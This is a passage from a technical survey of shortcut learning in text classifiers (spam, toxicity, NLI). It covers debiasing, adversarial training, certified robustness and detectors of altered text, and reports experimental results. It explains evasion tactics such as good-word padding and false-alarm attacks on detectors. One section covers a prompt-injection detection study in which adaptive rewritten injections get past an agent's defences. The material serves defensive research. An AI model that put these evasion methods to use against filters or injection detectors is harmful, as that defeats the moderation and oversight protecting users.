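*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) uses a simpler scheme under the same name. It gives a sentence pair less weight the more confident a hypothesis-only model is, whether or not that model is right. This would not remove the shortcut based on word A, because all 400 messages containing A would get the same weight, and 85% of that weight would still belong to allowed messages. On SNLI, the scheme left accuracy almost unchanged (89.3% before, 89.1% after) and reduced agreement with the hypothesis-only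 model from 49.9% to 45.0%. The drop in agreement is weak evidence that the classifier relies less on shortcuts, since even a perfect classifier agrees with the hypothesis-only model whenever that model is right.

### Giving more weight to the exceptions

Worst-group optimisation, also known as Group DRO, divides the training texts into groups by label and shortcut. In the spam example, the groups are allowed messages with A, allowed messages without it, blocked messages with it and blocked messages without it. Instead of the average loss over all texts, training minimises

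the maximum over all groups *g* of (average loss in *g*).

In practice, each group has a weight that rises while the group's loss is high, so the classifier can no longer do well while misclassifying the 60 blocked messages with A. But a large model can memorise 60 messages, so the method also needs a safeguard against overfitting. The developer must also know which group every training text belongs to.

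Developers can also train a classifier twice, which doesn't require grouping the texts by whether they contain a shortcut. They train an ordinary model, collect the training texts it gets wrong, and give those texts more weight when training a second model. If the first model relies on a shortcut, many of these texts should be ones where the shortcut points to the wrong label. However, some will be texts that were mislabelled, and a first model that fits its training data closely will get few texts wrong, leaving few to give more weight.

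### Changing the last stage of the model

A model like BERT turns a text into a long list of numbers, called features, and its last layer computes the label from them. Last-layer retraining, also called deep feature reweighting, keeps the rest of the model fixed and fits a new last layer on a set of texts in which all groups are the same size. The idea is that ordinary training already produces good features for both the real evidence and the shortcut, but the last layer gives them the wrong weights. Retraining only this layer takes little computation, and the developer needs group labels only for the balanced set.

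Erasure removes the shortcut from the list of numbers. The developer finds a direction *v*, of length one, that reveals whether the shortcut is present, and replaces each text's representation *h* with

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*) *v*.

This leaves nothing along *v* for the last layer to use. The classifier also loses any real evidence that lies along *v*. Fomin ran into this problem when removing the directions that identified a prompt's source.

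| Method | What the developer must know in advance |
|---|---|
| Product of experts | Which features the weak model should use |
| Worst-group optimisation | The group of every training text |
| Training twice | Nothing about the shortcut |
| Last-layer retraining | The group of each text in the balanced set |
| Erasure | Which texts contain the shortcut |

### Results on inference and toxicity

Ravuru and Srivastava compared several of these methods on BERT and RoBERTa. They sorted the texts into groups automatically, using the rules that UNMASK had found and confirmed, so nobody had to label them by hand.

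For inference, training used MNLI and testing used HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. The premise entails the hypothesis in only half the pairs. In the rest, entailment fails for one of three reasons. The hypothesis may reorder the words ("The nurse thanked the driver" and "The driver thanked the nurse"). It may copy consecutive words that don't form a clause in the premise ("The nurse beside the driver laughed" and "The driver laughed"). Or it may state as fact a clause that the premise contains but doesn't assert ("If the shop opened, the queue moved" and "The shop opened"). A model that always answers "entailment" therefore scores 50%.

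The toxicity experiment used CivilComments and measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any of 16 groups. Each group contains either the toxic or the harmless comments that mention one of eight identities. The table gives the results in per cent, averaged over three training runs.

| Method | BERT: HANS | RoBERTa: HANS | BERT: toxicity, worst group | RoBERTa: toxicity, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
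| Ordinary training | 52.4 | 74.5 | 59.0 | 55.7 |
| Product of experts | 63.8 | 78.0 | 66.0 | 64.9 |
| Product of experts with group weights | 65.0 | 78.6 | 64.7 | 61.8 |
| Training twice | 58.2 | 72.5 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Last-layer retraining | No gain | No gain | 71.8 | 72.1 |
| Retraining the whole model on balanced groups | 56.8 | 76.7 | 67.0 | 71.8 |
| Penalty on the shortcut's direction, with a worst-group loss | 59.6 | 75.3 | 67.1 | 67.6 |
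| Erasure | 57.3 | 71.6 | 65.4 | 64.6 |

The best method on HANS was product of experts with extra weight for rare combinations of label and pattern. It raised BERT's score by 12.58 points and lowered its ordinary accuracy on MNLI by at most 1.2 points. On the misleading half of HANS, BERT's accuracy rose from 5% to 37%, averaged over the three kinds of misleading pair, so it still got nearly two thirds of them wrong.

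Switching from BERT to a better model, RoBERTa, helped more than any repair of BERT. With ordinary training, RoBERTa got about 50% of the misleading pairs right. The repairs also gave inconsistent results. With plain product of experts, BERT's accuracy on reordered sentences was 37%, 51% and 75% in the three runs.

Last-layer retraining worked best for toxicity classification. It raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 58.97% to 71.84%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. An earlier paper had reported worst-group accuracy of 70.1% with hand-labelled groups. The difference is smaller than the variation between runs, so the automatically labelled groups worked about as well as the hand-labelled ones.

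The ranking of the methods reversed between the two tasks. Product of experts with group weights was best on HANS but worst on toxicity. Last-layer retraining was best on toxicity but did not help on inference, where it also lowered BERT's ordinary accuracy by 3.4 points. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that the toxicity shortcuts are mostly mentions of identities, and that a new last layer can easily give these less weight. The inference shortcuts involve several kinds of pattern spread over three labels, so correcting them may require changes deeper in the model. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

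Erasure lowered BERT's ordinary accuracy on MNLI by about 15 points. It raised accuracy on the misleading half of HANS to 40%, the highest figure for BERT. But on the pairs where "entailment" was correct, accuracy dropped to 72%, while it stayed above 97% with every other method. Part of the apparent gain may therefore have come from BERT predicting "entailment" less often.

Erasure lowered accuracy even more on film reviews, where erasing the directions for sentiment words like "superb" cut BERT's accuracy from 92.1% to 72.2%, probably because those directions carry much of the real evidence of a review's sentiment.

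Last-layer retraining can also be unstable. With the method's original settings, BERT's accuracy on MNLI was 51.5%, 72.1% and 79.7% in three runs that differed only in their random seed, while RoBERTa's accuracy stayed between 87.3% and 87.6%. For their main results, Ravuru and Srivastava used a different penalty on the weights, which gave stable results on both models. A developer should repeat any such repair with several seeds before trusting it.

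### Fewer false alarms, more missed abuse

The choice of patterns also affects which mistakes the repaired classifier makes. With product of experts on the toxicity data, UNMASK's patterns gave BERT a worst-group accuracy of 66.0%, while the ten words with the highest PMI gave 69.3%. Ravuru and Srivastava also found that, compared with the average of three simpler ways of choosing patterns, UNMASK's patterns made BERT more accurate on harmless comments about each of the eight identities, by up to 6.1 points, and less accurate on toxic comments about each of them, by up to 5.9 points.

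This is probably because UNMASK's patterns include identity terms, while the PMI words do not. The weak model therefore learned the link between identity terms and toxicity, and the main classifier learned less of it.

An invented example shows how this causes both effects. A detector flags comments that score above 0, and an identity term adds 2 to the score. A harmless comment about a mosque would score −1 without the term but scores 1 with it, so the detector flags it wrongly. A veiled insult aimed at Muslims contains no swear words and would score −0.5, but the term raises its score to 1.5, so the detector catches it. Removing the 2 points corrects the false alarm but makes the detector miss the insult, because it had relied on the shortcut and can't recognise the insult itself.

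Average accuracy over the 16 groups was between 77.6% and 78.2% for all four sets of patterns, so UNMASK's patterns mainly traded one kind of error for another: the classifier flagged fewer harmless comments but missed more abuse. This makes it easier for an attacker to publish abuse and harder to get harmless comments removed. To prevent both attacks, the classifier would have to get better at recognising abuse.

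### Estimating the groups from the model's errors

Zhou and Zhu (2024), in *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective*, combine last-layer retraining with the idea behind training twice. They first train BERT with a penalty that discourages its final features from duplicating one another. They then divide each class into texts that the model labels correctly and texts that it does not, and treat these as the groups. Finally, they retrain the last layer with the loss

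L = average over texts of (1 / *p*) × [ ordinary loss − λ × average over features of log PNS ].

Here *p* is the share of the data in the text's group. If the model got 3% of a class wrong, each misclassified text would count about 32 times as much as each correctly classified one in that class. PNS stands for the probability of necessity and sufficiency, which Joshi and colleagues applied separately to words. Zhou and Zhu apply it to the model's internal features, by setting one feature at a time to zero and checking how the prediction changes. The constant λ sets the weight of the PNS term.

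The table shows the results in per cent. The figures for the other methods come from an earlier paper. AFR also retrains the last layer, giving more weight to texts on which the model did badly.

| Method | Needs group labels | Toxicity: average | Toxicity: worst group | MNLI: average | MNLI: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 92.6 | 57.4 | 82.4 | 67.9 |
| Training twice | No | 91.1 | 69.3 | 78.6 | 72.6 |
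| AFR | No | 89.8 | 68.7 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| Zhou and Zhu's method | No | 90.0 | 70.7 | 80.7 | 75.2 |
| Worst-group optimisation | Yes | 88.9 | 69.9 | 81.4 | 77.7 |
| Last-layer retraining | Yes | 87.2 | 70.1 | 82.1 | 74.7 |

Zhou and Zhu's method had the highest worst-group accuracy on the toxicity data, but it beat training twice by only 1.4 points, and they ran each experiment once. Training twice worked well in their experiments, but Ravuru and Srivastava could not use it on the same dataset because their BERT model misclassified only about 3% of the texts, which left too few errors to learn from. Training twice therefore seems to depend heavily on how the first model is trained.

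The causal term may not find real causes, because a shortcut that usually leads to the correct label can look both necessary and sufficient when the developer removes it from the model's features. The term therefore depends on the reweighting to expose the cases where the shortcut fails. In an experiment with planted writing styles, the causal term alone raised worst-group accuracy from 85.0% to 85.8%, while the full method reached 88.7%.

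In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Counterfactual Contrastive Learning*, Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) apply the same two probabilities to words in sentiment classification. They point out that simpler measures of a word's causal effect give lower values when other words in the sentence express the same sentiment. Such measures can therefore make real evidence look like a shortcut.

### Would a generative classifier avoid the problem?

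BERT and logistic regression are discriminative classifiers, which learn the probability of each label given the text. A generative classifier instead learns how probable a text is under each label, then picks the label that best accounts for it. Naive Bayes works this way, and a language model can do the same with whole sentences. Some researchers have argued, mostly from work on images, that generative classifiers avoid shortcuts.

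Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026) found in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, that generative classifiers do not inherently rely less on shortcuts than discriminative ones. In their most controlled test, they trained a small generative network and a discriminative one of nearly equal size on the same artificial data, in which an accidental feature matched the label 90% of the time. The generative network had lower worst-group accuracy than the discriminative one with small, medium and large training sets. A generative model has to account for everything in its input, including features that are irrelevant to the label, so the correct label looks improbable if those features are unusual for it.

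A language model then rewrote film reviews in youth slang or in Shakespeare's style. When 90% of the training reviews paired slang with praise or Shakespeare's style with criticism, worst-group accuracy was about 27% for BERT and near zero for a generative classifier built on GPT-2. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy was 44.8% for BERT and 32.8% for the GPT-2 classifier.

The smallest generative model scored 0% on its worst group in CivilComments, but probably not because it relied on a shortcut. Its overall accuracy of 88.6% and its F1 match those of a model that labels every comment harmless, so it had apparently learned nothing useful.

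A compromise tried by Kasa and colleagues did better in some cases. They trained models on texts with the label attached, then had them predict only the label. Worst-group accuracy on CivilComments was 40.6% for GPT-2 trained this way and 50.0% for a model that fills in masked words.

The comparisons on text are less reliable than the artificial test, because BERT and GPT-2 differ in many other ways and each text model was trained with only one random seed. BERT's worst-group accuracy after ordinary training was also 14 points lower here than in Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments on the same dataset. This difference is larger than the 12-point gap between BERT and GPT-2, so worst-group figures from different papers are hard to compare.

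### Does better worst-group accuracy make evasion harder?

If a repair stops the classifier from using word A, adding A to a message no longer helps an attacker. But worst-group accuracy can rise even if the classifier still relies on A as much as before.

Changing a classifier's decision threshold can raise accuracy on its worst group without changing which words it uses. Only about 11% of the training comments in CivilComments are toxic, so an ordinary classifier tends to label comments harmless. In Ravuru and Srivastava's test, BERT's worst group was toxic comments that mention Christians. Flagging more comments of every kind would raise accuracy on that group and lower the average. *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling* (2024) demonstrates this kind of trade by adjusting a finished model's class scores, with no further training, to exchange average accuracy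 for worst-group accuracy.

This does not necessarily stop an attacker, as the spam filter shows. Word A has a weight of −1.73, and the filter blocks messages that score above 0. A spam message that naturally contains A and scores −0.5 gets through. If the developer lowers the threshold to −1, the filter catches it, and accuracy improves on the group of spam messages with A. But a spam message without A that scores 0.5 is blocked at either threshold, and if an attacker adds A, its score falls to −1.23 and it gets through at both.

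A threshold effect might also explain why the five repairs in Zhou and Zhu's comparison all scored between 68.7% and 70.7% on the toxicity data, and all lowered average accuracy, but those results do not show how the models' use of identity terms changed. Ravuru and Srivastava provide more direct evidence that debiasing reduces reliance on shortcuts. They repeated their removal edits on debiased BERT models and found that the average shift in probability was 60% to 62% smaller with methods based on balanced groups, and 52% smaller with product of experts. In a filter that adds up weights, a 60% reduction would mean an attacker had to add about two and a half times as many words, making evasion harder but still possible.

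Worst-group accuracy also covers only the shortcuts used to define the groups. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of spurious correlations, warns that a model may start relying on other shortcuts as training reduces its use of the chosen ones. An attacker with a ranked list of words can therefore try the next word when one stops working. *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2020) compared several general strategies and found that none reliably improved robustness on every adversarial dataset tested.

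Few studies of text classifiers appear to measure both worst-group accuracy and evasion. Ravuru and Srivastava, Zhou and Zhu, and Kasa and colleagues all report worst-group accuracy, but none reports how often adding words to a text gets it past the repaired classifier.

Work on images and artificial data suggests that a model that relies less on shortcuts can even be easier to attack. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) describes an experiment where most images of some classes had a red tint and most images of the others had a green one. The more reliably the tint predicted the class, the better the model withstood attacks. However, the tint and class were linked in the same way in the test images as in the training images. Such attacks also usually make only small changes to an image, which may leave the tint largely intact, whereas someone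 attacking a text classifier can add a word that the classifier uses as a shortcut.

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, find in theory and on artificial data that training on slightly altered inputs can reduce reliance on an accidental feature when that feature is only moderately linked to the label. When the link is very strong, this works only if the real feature is easier to learn than the accidental one.

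A developer should therefore measure evasion separately, by running the insertion test before and after the repair with the classifier set to the same false-alarm rate. The test should include both high-ranking words that the repair targeted and ones that it did not.

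## Adversarial training, guarantees and detection of altered text

While debiasing targets patterns in the data, adversarial training targets evasion itself, by training the classifier on inputs altered to fool its current version. In mathematical terms, the developer looks for

minimum over weights θ of: average over texts of [ maximum over allowed changes of loss(θ, changed text, true label) ].

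The inner maximisation represents an attacker who finds the most damaging change to each text. The outer minimisation adjusts the model's weights so that even this change does little harm. Training alternates between the two steps.

The inner step is hard for text. An attack on an image can follow the gradient by making each pixel slightly brighter or darker, but there is no word halfway between "free" and "gratis". Trying every change is impractical. If an attacker may replace any five words of a 40-word message, with ten candidates for each, there are about 66 billion possible versions, and the search must be repeated whenever the model's weights change. Each version must also keep the original message's true label, which no program can check reliably. Developers therefore approximate this step by swapping words, having a language model rewrite the text, or perturbing the model's internal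 features.

### Swapping words

Xu and colleagues, who proposed the robustness measure ρ (how rarely replacing a single word changes the verdict), train on single-word swaps. In half of each training batch, they make the swap estimated from gradients to be most damaging. The other half is a random mix of unaltered texts, texts with a random word swapped in, and texts with a swapped-in word that is much more common in another class. This last kind trains the classifier directly against the words at the top of a word ranking.

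The table gives averages, in per cent, for BERT over the four datasets. A2T is an earlier method of adversarial training that also uses gradients.

| Extra training | Ordinary accuracy | ρ, training texts | ρ, test texts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89 | 81 | 79 | 88 |
| Random swaps | 88 | 91 | 84 | 79 |
| A2T | 89 | 88 | 82 | 72 |
| Xu and colleagues' method | 89 | 96 | 88 | 57 |

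Their method raised ρ by 14.6 percentage points for BERT and 13.9 for DistilBERT, and cut the success rate of their single-word attack by 30.4 and 21.2 points respectively. Accuracy barely fell, but the attack still worked on more than half of the texts.

The gains in ρ were smaller on test texts, at 8.7 and 8.4 points. On one set of film reviews, BERT's ρ reached 99.8% on the training texts but only 83.1% on the test texts. Some swaps should change the label, so a score of 99.8% suggests that the classifier had partly memorised its training reviews. Random swaps also improved ρ more than A2T did but reduced attack success less, which is consistent with ρ describing an average word.

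### Rewriting the text or perturbing the features

The other two approximations both appear in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026), a study of prompt injection. Its detector checks each sentence of a text and deletes the malicious ones before an AI agent reads the text. The detector represents each sentence by two sets of numbers. One encodes the sentence alone, and the other encodes how much the sentence changes the representation of the user's request and the whole document. A small neural network then classifies the sentence.

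For the rewriting method, they had a language model rephrase each malicious instruction three times in each of seven styles. They generated these versions once, before the adversarial training, and did not select the ones that fooled the detector. For the feature method, they changed the feature values directly, taking one step in the direction that most increased the detector's loss. They capped each change at a quarter of the features' average size and recalculated the changes as the detector learned. The resulting values need not correspond to any possible sentence.

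In both cases they minimised

α × (loss on altered examples) + (1 − α) × (loss on original examples).

The detectors were tested on AgentDojo, a set of agent tasks in banking, workplace chat and travel. The attacker was another language model, which rewrote each instruction over six rounds using feedback from the defended agent. The table shows the percentage of tasks the agent completed without an attack and the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

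| α | Features: tasks completed | Features: attacks succeeded | Rewriting: tasks completed | Rewriting: attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no adversarial training) | 57.6 | 8.0 | 57.6 | 8.0 |
| 0.005 | 57.7 | 6.6 | 57.1 | 6.6 |
| 0.01 | 49.4 | 4.2 | 50.5 | 3.8 |
| 0.05 | 44.0 | 2.1 | 41.7 | 0.0 |
| 0.1 | 44.0 | 1.9 | 24.6 | 0.0 |

Without any detector, the agent completed 65.8% of tasks and 52.5% of attacks succeeded, so the ordinary detector was already blocking most of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Adversarial training could stop the rest, but the agent's task completion rate then fell by about 16 percentage points. Liu and colleagues call this drop modest, which seems to understate it.

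The feature method did surprisingly well. The test attacks were rewrites by a language model, which should have favoured the detector trained on rewrites, yet the two methods gave nearly the same results up to an α of 0.01. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that standard tools from image research may work for text. But they trained only the small network, and the perturbed features were its direct input, so the result may not carry over to training a whole language model this way.

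Results are noisier on AgentDyn, a harder benchmark. The agent completed 36.7% of tasks when the detector without adversarial training ran at its usual threshold, but only 18.3% at a lower threshold and 23.3% at a higher one. Raising the threshold deletes fewer sentences and should not reduce the number of completed tasks, so differences of ten points or more may be due to chance. At an α of 0.05, though, task completion clearly fell, to 7.0% with the feature method and 3.3% with rewriting.

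The study also shows why testers should use adaptive attacks. PIGuard, the malicious-prompt detector that its developers retrained on harmless uses of trigger words, stopped every fixed attack on AgentDojo, but 26.7% of the adaptive attacks succeeded. Liu and colleagues did not test word swaps, so no single experiment ranks all three approximations.

### Larger models and larger budgets

A larger model is not a substitute for adversarial training. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers from two families of language models, with 7.6 million to about 14 billion parameters, on tasks that included spam detection. Their main attack used gradients to find ten tokens to add to the end of each text. On film reviews, it succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion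 parameters. On spam, however, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one about 50 times smaller. The smallest and largest models in that family were both at least 98% accurate on unaltered spam data, so ordinary accuracy was again no indication of how vulnerable a model was.

Adversarial training made models of every size more robust. Larger models needed fewer altered examples to reach a given robustness, but more computation overall, because each example took more computation to process. In all the models Howe and colleagues studied, the attack succeeded more often if attacker and defender both doubled their computation. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and they suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage, but this extrapolates beyond the sizes they tested.

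For a spam filter, the comparison may be too pessimistic, because the defender trains once while this attack needs a new search for every message. A spammer who sends the same text to everyone, or finds a universal trigger, avoids most of that searching.

### Changes that the training left out

Adversarial training does not correct a shortcut that lies outside the set of allowed changes. Suppose a filter treats "kind regards" as a sign of legitimate mail, and its developer trains it only on synonym swaps. No swap adds "kind regards" to a spam message, so the inner maximum never includes such a message. Training therefore adds no penalty for relying on the phrase, and a spammer can still exploit the shortcut by adding it.

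*A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks* (Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge, 2008) makes the same point about retraining spam filters on padded messages. In their experiments, adding ten good words to half of the training spam restored much of the filters' performance. But they warn that this works only if later attacks use the same good words.

Adversarial training gives some protection against types of attack not used in training. Xu and colleagues' training also reduced the success of attacks that could change several words in 20 of 24 comparisons. Howe and colleagues found that larger models were often more robust to a type of attack absent from their training. These new attacks still changed or added individual words or tokens, so the results provide little evidence about protection against changes of style. A developer should keep at least one quite different type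 of attack out of training and use it only for testing.

### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate is a proof that no change to a particular text, within a stated limit, can alter the label the classifier gives it. It covers every possible word, including shortcuts nobody has found. A certificate against word substitution holds if an attacker replaces up to *r* words, and one against insertion holds if an attacker adds up to *r* words.

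Random deletion can provide both. The developer makes many copies of a text, deletes each word in each copy with probability ψ, classifies the remains, and takes the most common label. Let μ be the probability that a copy gets this label. If an attacker inserts *r* words, there is a probability ψ^*r* that a copy loses all of them, and what remains is then just like a copy of the original text. The label's probability on the altered text is therefore at least

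ψ^*r* × μ.

With two labels, the verdict cannot change while this bound is above one half. For example, if ψ is 0.9 and μ is 0.98, the bound is 0.52 for six inserted words and 0.47 for seven, so the certificate covers six. For *r* replaced words, the bound is μ − (1 − ψ^*r*), which also covers six in this example. The developer has to estimate μ from a sample of copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability, not certainty.

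Random masking is similar, but replaces words with a blank marker instead of deleting them. Masking can completely hide a substituted word, but an inserted word still makes the text longer when masked, so this argument gives no guarantee against insertion.

The drawback is that the classifier receives only fragments of the text, a tenth of the words when ψ is 0.9. A lower ψ preserves more of the text but weakens the guarantee. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem by deleting a larger share of the words in long texts, which can usually lose more words and still be classified. This complicates the proof, because an attacker who adds words also changes the deletion rate. The proof therefore assumes the worst classifier that fits the observed votes and covers every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions up to the edit limit.

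Huang and colleagues report little or no loss of ordinary accuracy on four language tasks. They also report that the median number of altered texts covered by a certificate rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude over earlier methods. Only about five extra edits would account for that increase, because there are about six million ways to insert one word into a 200-word text, given a vocabulary of 30,000.

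Certificates of this kind work much better against short triggers than against padding. Lowd and Meek's best guessing attack on naive Bayes used 112 insertions. Certifying a verdict against that many would require a fixed deletion rate above 99.3%, which would leave about two words of a 300-word message.

A certificate also guarantees only that the label will not change, whether or not it is correct. If the certificate covers the insertion of any one word, the label stays the same even when inserting "not" reverses the meaning.

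### Judging a message in segments

Some defences work when a message arrives. To stop good words from outweighing the rest of a message, Jorgensen and colleagues divided each email into segments and treated it as spam if any segment was spam. Their model calculates

P(legitimate email) = product over segments of P(legitimate segment).

Suppose a filter gives the spam part of a message a score of 3 and the padding a score of −4, where positive scores mean spam. The total is −1, so the message gets through. A filter that instead judges the two parts separately would give the spam part about a 5% chance of being legitimate and the padding 98%. Multiplying these still gives about 5%, so this filter blocks the message however much padding the spammer adds.

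They tried four ways of dividing an email. One cut it in half. Another sorted its words into spam-like, neutral and legitimate groups, using word frequencies in the training data. The other two compared the email with the average spam and the average legitimate message, by projection or by subtraction. They trained on older mail, tested on newer mail, and added 500 good words to half of the spam. The table shows the percentage of all spam caught, with the threshold set so that 90% of blocked messages were spam. The last column is a rough estimate for the padded half, assuming each filter caught unpadded spam as well as before.

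| Filter | No padding | Half of spam padded | Padded spam caught (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 98.4 | 50.0 | 2 |
| Support vector machine | 98.4 | 53.1 | 8 |
| Logistic regression | 98.6 | 56.7 | 15 |
| Segments: subtraction | 97.4 | 56.5 | 16 |
| Segments: projection | 93.8 | 60.7 | 28 |
| Segments: two halves | 97.2 | 67.3 | 37 |
| Segments: sorted words | 96.3 | 92.7 | 89 |

Sorting the words worked far better than the other methods. Cutting the message in half fails if the padding is long enough to dominate both halves, or if the spammer spreads it out. When Jorgensen and colleagues scattered the good words through the text, the share of spam caught by the filter that halves messages fell from 67.3% to 50.6%. Scattering did not affect the sorting method, which ignores word position.

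The legitimate words are still useful evidence. A filter that discarded them and the neutral words was immune to padding but never caught more than 75.7% of spam. When the attacker knew every good word the filter used and added them all to every spam message, even the sorted-word filter caught only 74% of spam, with many more false alarms. Jorgensen and colleagues considered all the filters defeated in that case.

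Checking a text segment by segment can also increase false alarms in long texts. If a filter wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless sentences, and its errors are independent, it will flag nearly 10% of harmless 20-sentence emails. Liu and colleagues' detector limits the damage from false alarms by deleting only the suspicious sentence, but it can't separate a malicious instruction from useful information in the same sentence.

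### Cleaning or flagging altered text

Text normalisation undoes misspellings, odd spacing and similar disguises before classification. It can restore words that a filter would otherwise miss, but it leaves correctly spelled good words alone. It can also remove useful evidence, because spammers misspell words and a filter can learn from that. In the SMS experiment in *Evasion Attacks*, normalisation made the classifier miss the one spam message that it had caught only because of added typos, though this was only one message.

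A separate detector can instead look for signs that someone has altered a text. *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses ELECTRA, a language model trained to spot words that another model has swapped into a sentence. The detector masks the five words that ELECTRA rates as most out of place and runs the classifier again. If the classifier's confidence in its first answer changes by more than about 0.3, the detector flags the text. The reasoning is that an attack depends on a few carefully chosen words, while an unaltered text usually keeps its label with its five oddest words masked.

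The detector needs only two queries to the classifier and no access to its internals. Its AUC was between 0.965 and 0.989 against four attacks that changed individual words, tested on three datasets. With the threshold set to flag 10% of unaltered texts, it caught at least 96% of altered ones. But if only one text in a thousand were altered, only about 1% of the texts flagged at that threshold would be altered ones.

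Zhu and colleagues note that the detector needs a version of ELECTRA for each language. Shortcuts pose a bigger problem, because good words may not look out of place. A polite closing paragraph reads naturally, and masking five words would leave most of it intact. Zhu and colleagues did not test that kind of padding.

An attacker can also target the detector instead of the classifier. In *RedHerring Attack*, Rusert (2025) altered texts so that three earlier detectors reported an attack while the classifier still gave the right label. The method inserts words next to those that matter most to the classifier, and keeps insertions that set off the detector without changing the classifier's label. Across four datasets, the detectors' average accuracy fell by 20 to 71 points, while the classifiers became slightly more accurate.

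The alarms were technically correct, since someone had altered the texts. Rusert counts them as errors because a moderator who checks one finds that the text was classified correctly and may stop trusting the detector. In a small test, three people agreed with the detector on 41% of these texts, compared with 67% of texts from an ordinary attack and 87% of unaltered ones. The attacker aims to waste the moderators' time or get the company to switch the detector off.

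Training one of the detectors on such texts improved its accuracy by only 5 to 9 points, and it still got more than 80% of them wrong. A simpler remedy was to ignore the detector's alarm when the classifier was very confident. For one detector, a confidence threshold of about 0.9 raised accuracy on these texts from 34.9% to 82.6% but lowered it on ordinary attacks from 96.8% to 88.9%. An attacker who knows the rule could make the classifier confidently wrong, but Rusert did not test this.

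### Choosing a defence

No study compares all these defences on one classifier, so the table is a judgement based on separate experiments. It also includes the repairs to data and training, and a developer can combine several of the measures listed.

| Type of shortcut | Access needed | Cost | Defence to try first | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few known, irrelevant words | Training data | Low | Balance or edit the data and retrain | The next words on the attacker's list |
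| Mentions of known groups | Model and a balanced set of texts | Low | Retrain the last layer | May miss more abuse |
| Many single words, some unknown | Training data and model | Medium | Train on damaging word swaps | Padding and changes of style |
| Wording or style of whole sentences | Training data and model | Medium | Train on rewrites by a language model | More harmless text blocked |
| The same, with no budget for rewriting | Training data and model | Low | Perturb the features in training | Uncertain link to real text |
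| Short inserted triggers, words unknown | Training data and model | High, with many runs per text | Random deletion with a certificate | Long padding |
| Padding with harmless text | Training data | Low | Sort words into segments | An attacker who knows the filter's words |
| Misspellings and odd spacing | Incoming text | Low | Normalise the text | Correctly spelled good words |
| Swapped words that look out of place | Classifier's confidence scores | Low, with two queries per text | Detect altered text | Natural-sounding additions and deliberate false alarms |
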